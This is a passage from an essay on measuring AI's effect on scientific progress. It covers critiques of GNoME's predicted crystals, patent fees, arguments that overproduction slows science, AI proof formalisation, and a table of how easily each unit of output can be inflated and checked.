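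In 2024, the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of the 381,000 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many closely resembled known compounds, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements that made them impractical for products. They also objected to the word "materials", since nobody had shown that the crystals had a useful function. They still expected the list to contain some interesting compounds.

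Laboratory work has confirmed part of the claim. Other scientists had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. This is good evidence that GNoME can identify real compounds, but those discoveries belong to the scientists who made them. A companion paper reported that an automated laboratory in Berkeley made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that the laboratory had not made any new materials. About two thirds of the reported successes were probably known compounds whose atoms are arranged less regularly than the predictions assumed.

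A prospective test would turn such predictions into a usable count. Suppose independent chemists pick 200 of the 381,000 crystals at random and try to make them. If four are new and useful, we can estimate that the list contains about 7,600 such materials (381,000 × 4/200), with a wide margin of error. Adding worthless predictions would not help the company raise this estimate, because the success rate would fall in proportion.

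### Patents

AI also makes patent applications cheaper to write. Several companies sell software that drafts them, and the US Patent Office generally does not require applicants to disclose that they used it, so official records don't show how many filings were written by AI. But applicants still have to pay filing fees. Since 2025, the basic fees for a large company have been about $2,000 per application, so 100,000 extra filings would cost at least $200 million. Patent counts are therefore more expensive to inflate than paper counts, though the largest AI companies could still afford to do it.

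U.S. patent counts will also miss inventions that an AI system conceives entirely by itself, unless applicants exaggerate what the humans did, which they have a strong incentive to do. Nobody can patent such inventions in the United States, because a court ruled in 2022 that only a human can be an inventor. The Patent Office's guidance of November 2025 treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment.

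We could count only the patents that owners pay to renew. This would remove many worthless filings, but we would have to wait longer for the result, because the first renewal fee in the United States is due three and a half years after the grant.

### Can production rise while progress slows?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI could slow science down even as it helps individual scientists. The number of papers published each year rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures available, stayed constant or slowed. They suspect that overproduction is part of the cause. Like Chu and Evans, they think too many papers leave little attention for new ideas, and they add that universities discourage risky work by rewarding people who publish a lot. If they are right, using AI to produce more papers would not speed up progress, because production is not what limits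 it.

They also expect more errors. By their count, mistakes in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields before generative AI arrived. A review of more than 400 papers that used AI to diagnose COVID-19 found that none had produced a clinically useful tool. More results also do not help if the underlying theory is wrong. Geologists once explained mountains by the cooling of the Earth, and no number of papers based on that idea would have been worth as much as the theory of plate tectonics.

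The usual reply is that these critics are discussing AI like the language models of 2025, while the leaders of AI companies are predicting what far more capable systems will do. An AI that could come up with plate tectonics would do much more than speed up the production of papers. I think this reply is right about errors and bad theories, since better models could make fewer mistakes and produce better theories. It is less convincing about attention, because if people have to understand a result before it counts as progress, better models could lengthen the queue of results waiting to be understood.

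Mathematics provides some evidence for both sides. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Daniel Litt says that AI models solved perhaps eight problems in the first round of First Proof, a test using research questions, but produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Scientific American reports that the organisers paid experts to grade a later round's answers in two days, whereas checking a typical proof takes half a year or more. By late October, mathematicians meeting at the Royal Society were warning that AI companies' secrecy could create an illusion of progress.

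On the other hand, AI has been making it much faster to check mathematical proofs, though medicine still has to wait for trials. In May 2026, Meta claimed to have formalised 26 mathematics textbooks, but the results were full of errors. In September, Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and independent experts accepted the result. By November, the agents could do it in 30 hours. According to Quanta Magazine, the startup Axiom Math then formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages, and reported 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. Narayanan and Kapoor had allowed that AI could help by finding errors.

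### Which units are easiest to inflate?

The table ranks the units from easiest to hardest to inflate. The order of neighbouring rows is debatable, but the top and bottom rows differ greatly.

| Unit | How someone could inflate it | What would restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions and researcher-years | Run the model for longer | Laboratory tests of a random sample |
| Papers | Generate more text, or split up results | Replication, and use by unconnected researchers |
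| Solved problems | Choose easy problems, or invent new ones | Formal proof, with a list of problems that outsiders fixed in advance |
| Patents | File more applications and pay the fees | Renewal, and use in products |
| Major discoveries | Flood the panel with candidates and publicity | Replication, and a panel that does not know who made each discovery |
| Performance of technologies | Build a device that does well only on the chosen measure | Independent tests in normal use |
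| TFP | Very difficult, since customers have to pay for the output | Corrections for capacity use and unmeasured investment |
| Life expectancy | Nearly impossible where death records are good | None needed for the count, though we still have to separate out the effect of science |

The units at the bottom of the table are hard to inflate because they depend on many people using the results, but this also makes them slow to respond. For an early reading, we have to use units from the top half and multiply each count by the share of items that pass the check. If AI produces ten times as many papers but the share that replicate falls from 60% to 12%, the number of papers that replicate only doubles.

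We also have to apply the same check to the years before AI. Many older papers would fail a replication test too, and Axiom's 96 errors came from work that human referees had approved. If we discarded AI's failures but counted every human paper, we would underestimate the compression factor.

Checks can also be gamed. AI-written papers can cite one another and so look widely used, which is why "use by others" should count only use by people or organisations with no stake in the result. Replication is harder to game if an independent group waits until papers are published to choose which ones to repeat. Researchers then can't know in advance which results to make especially solid, so they can raise the pass rate only by doing better work throughout.
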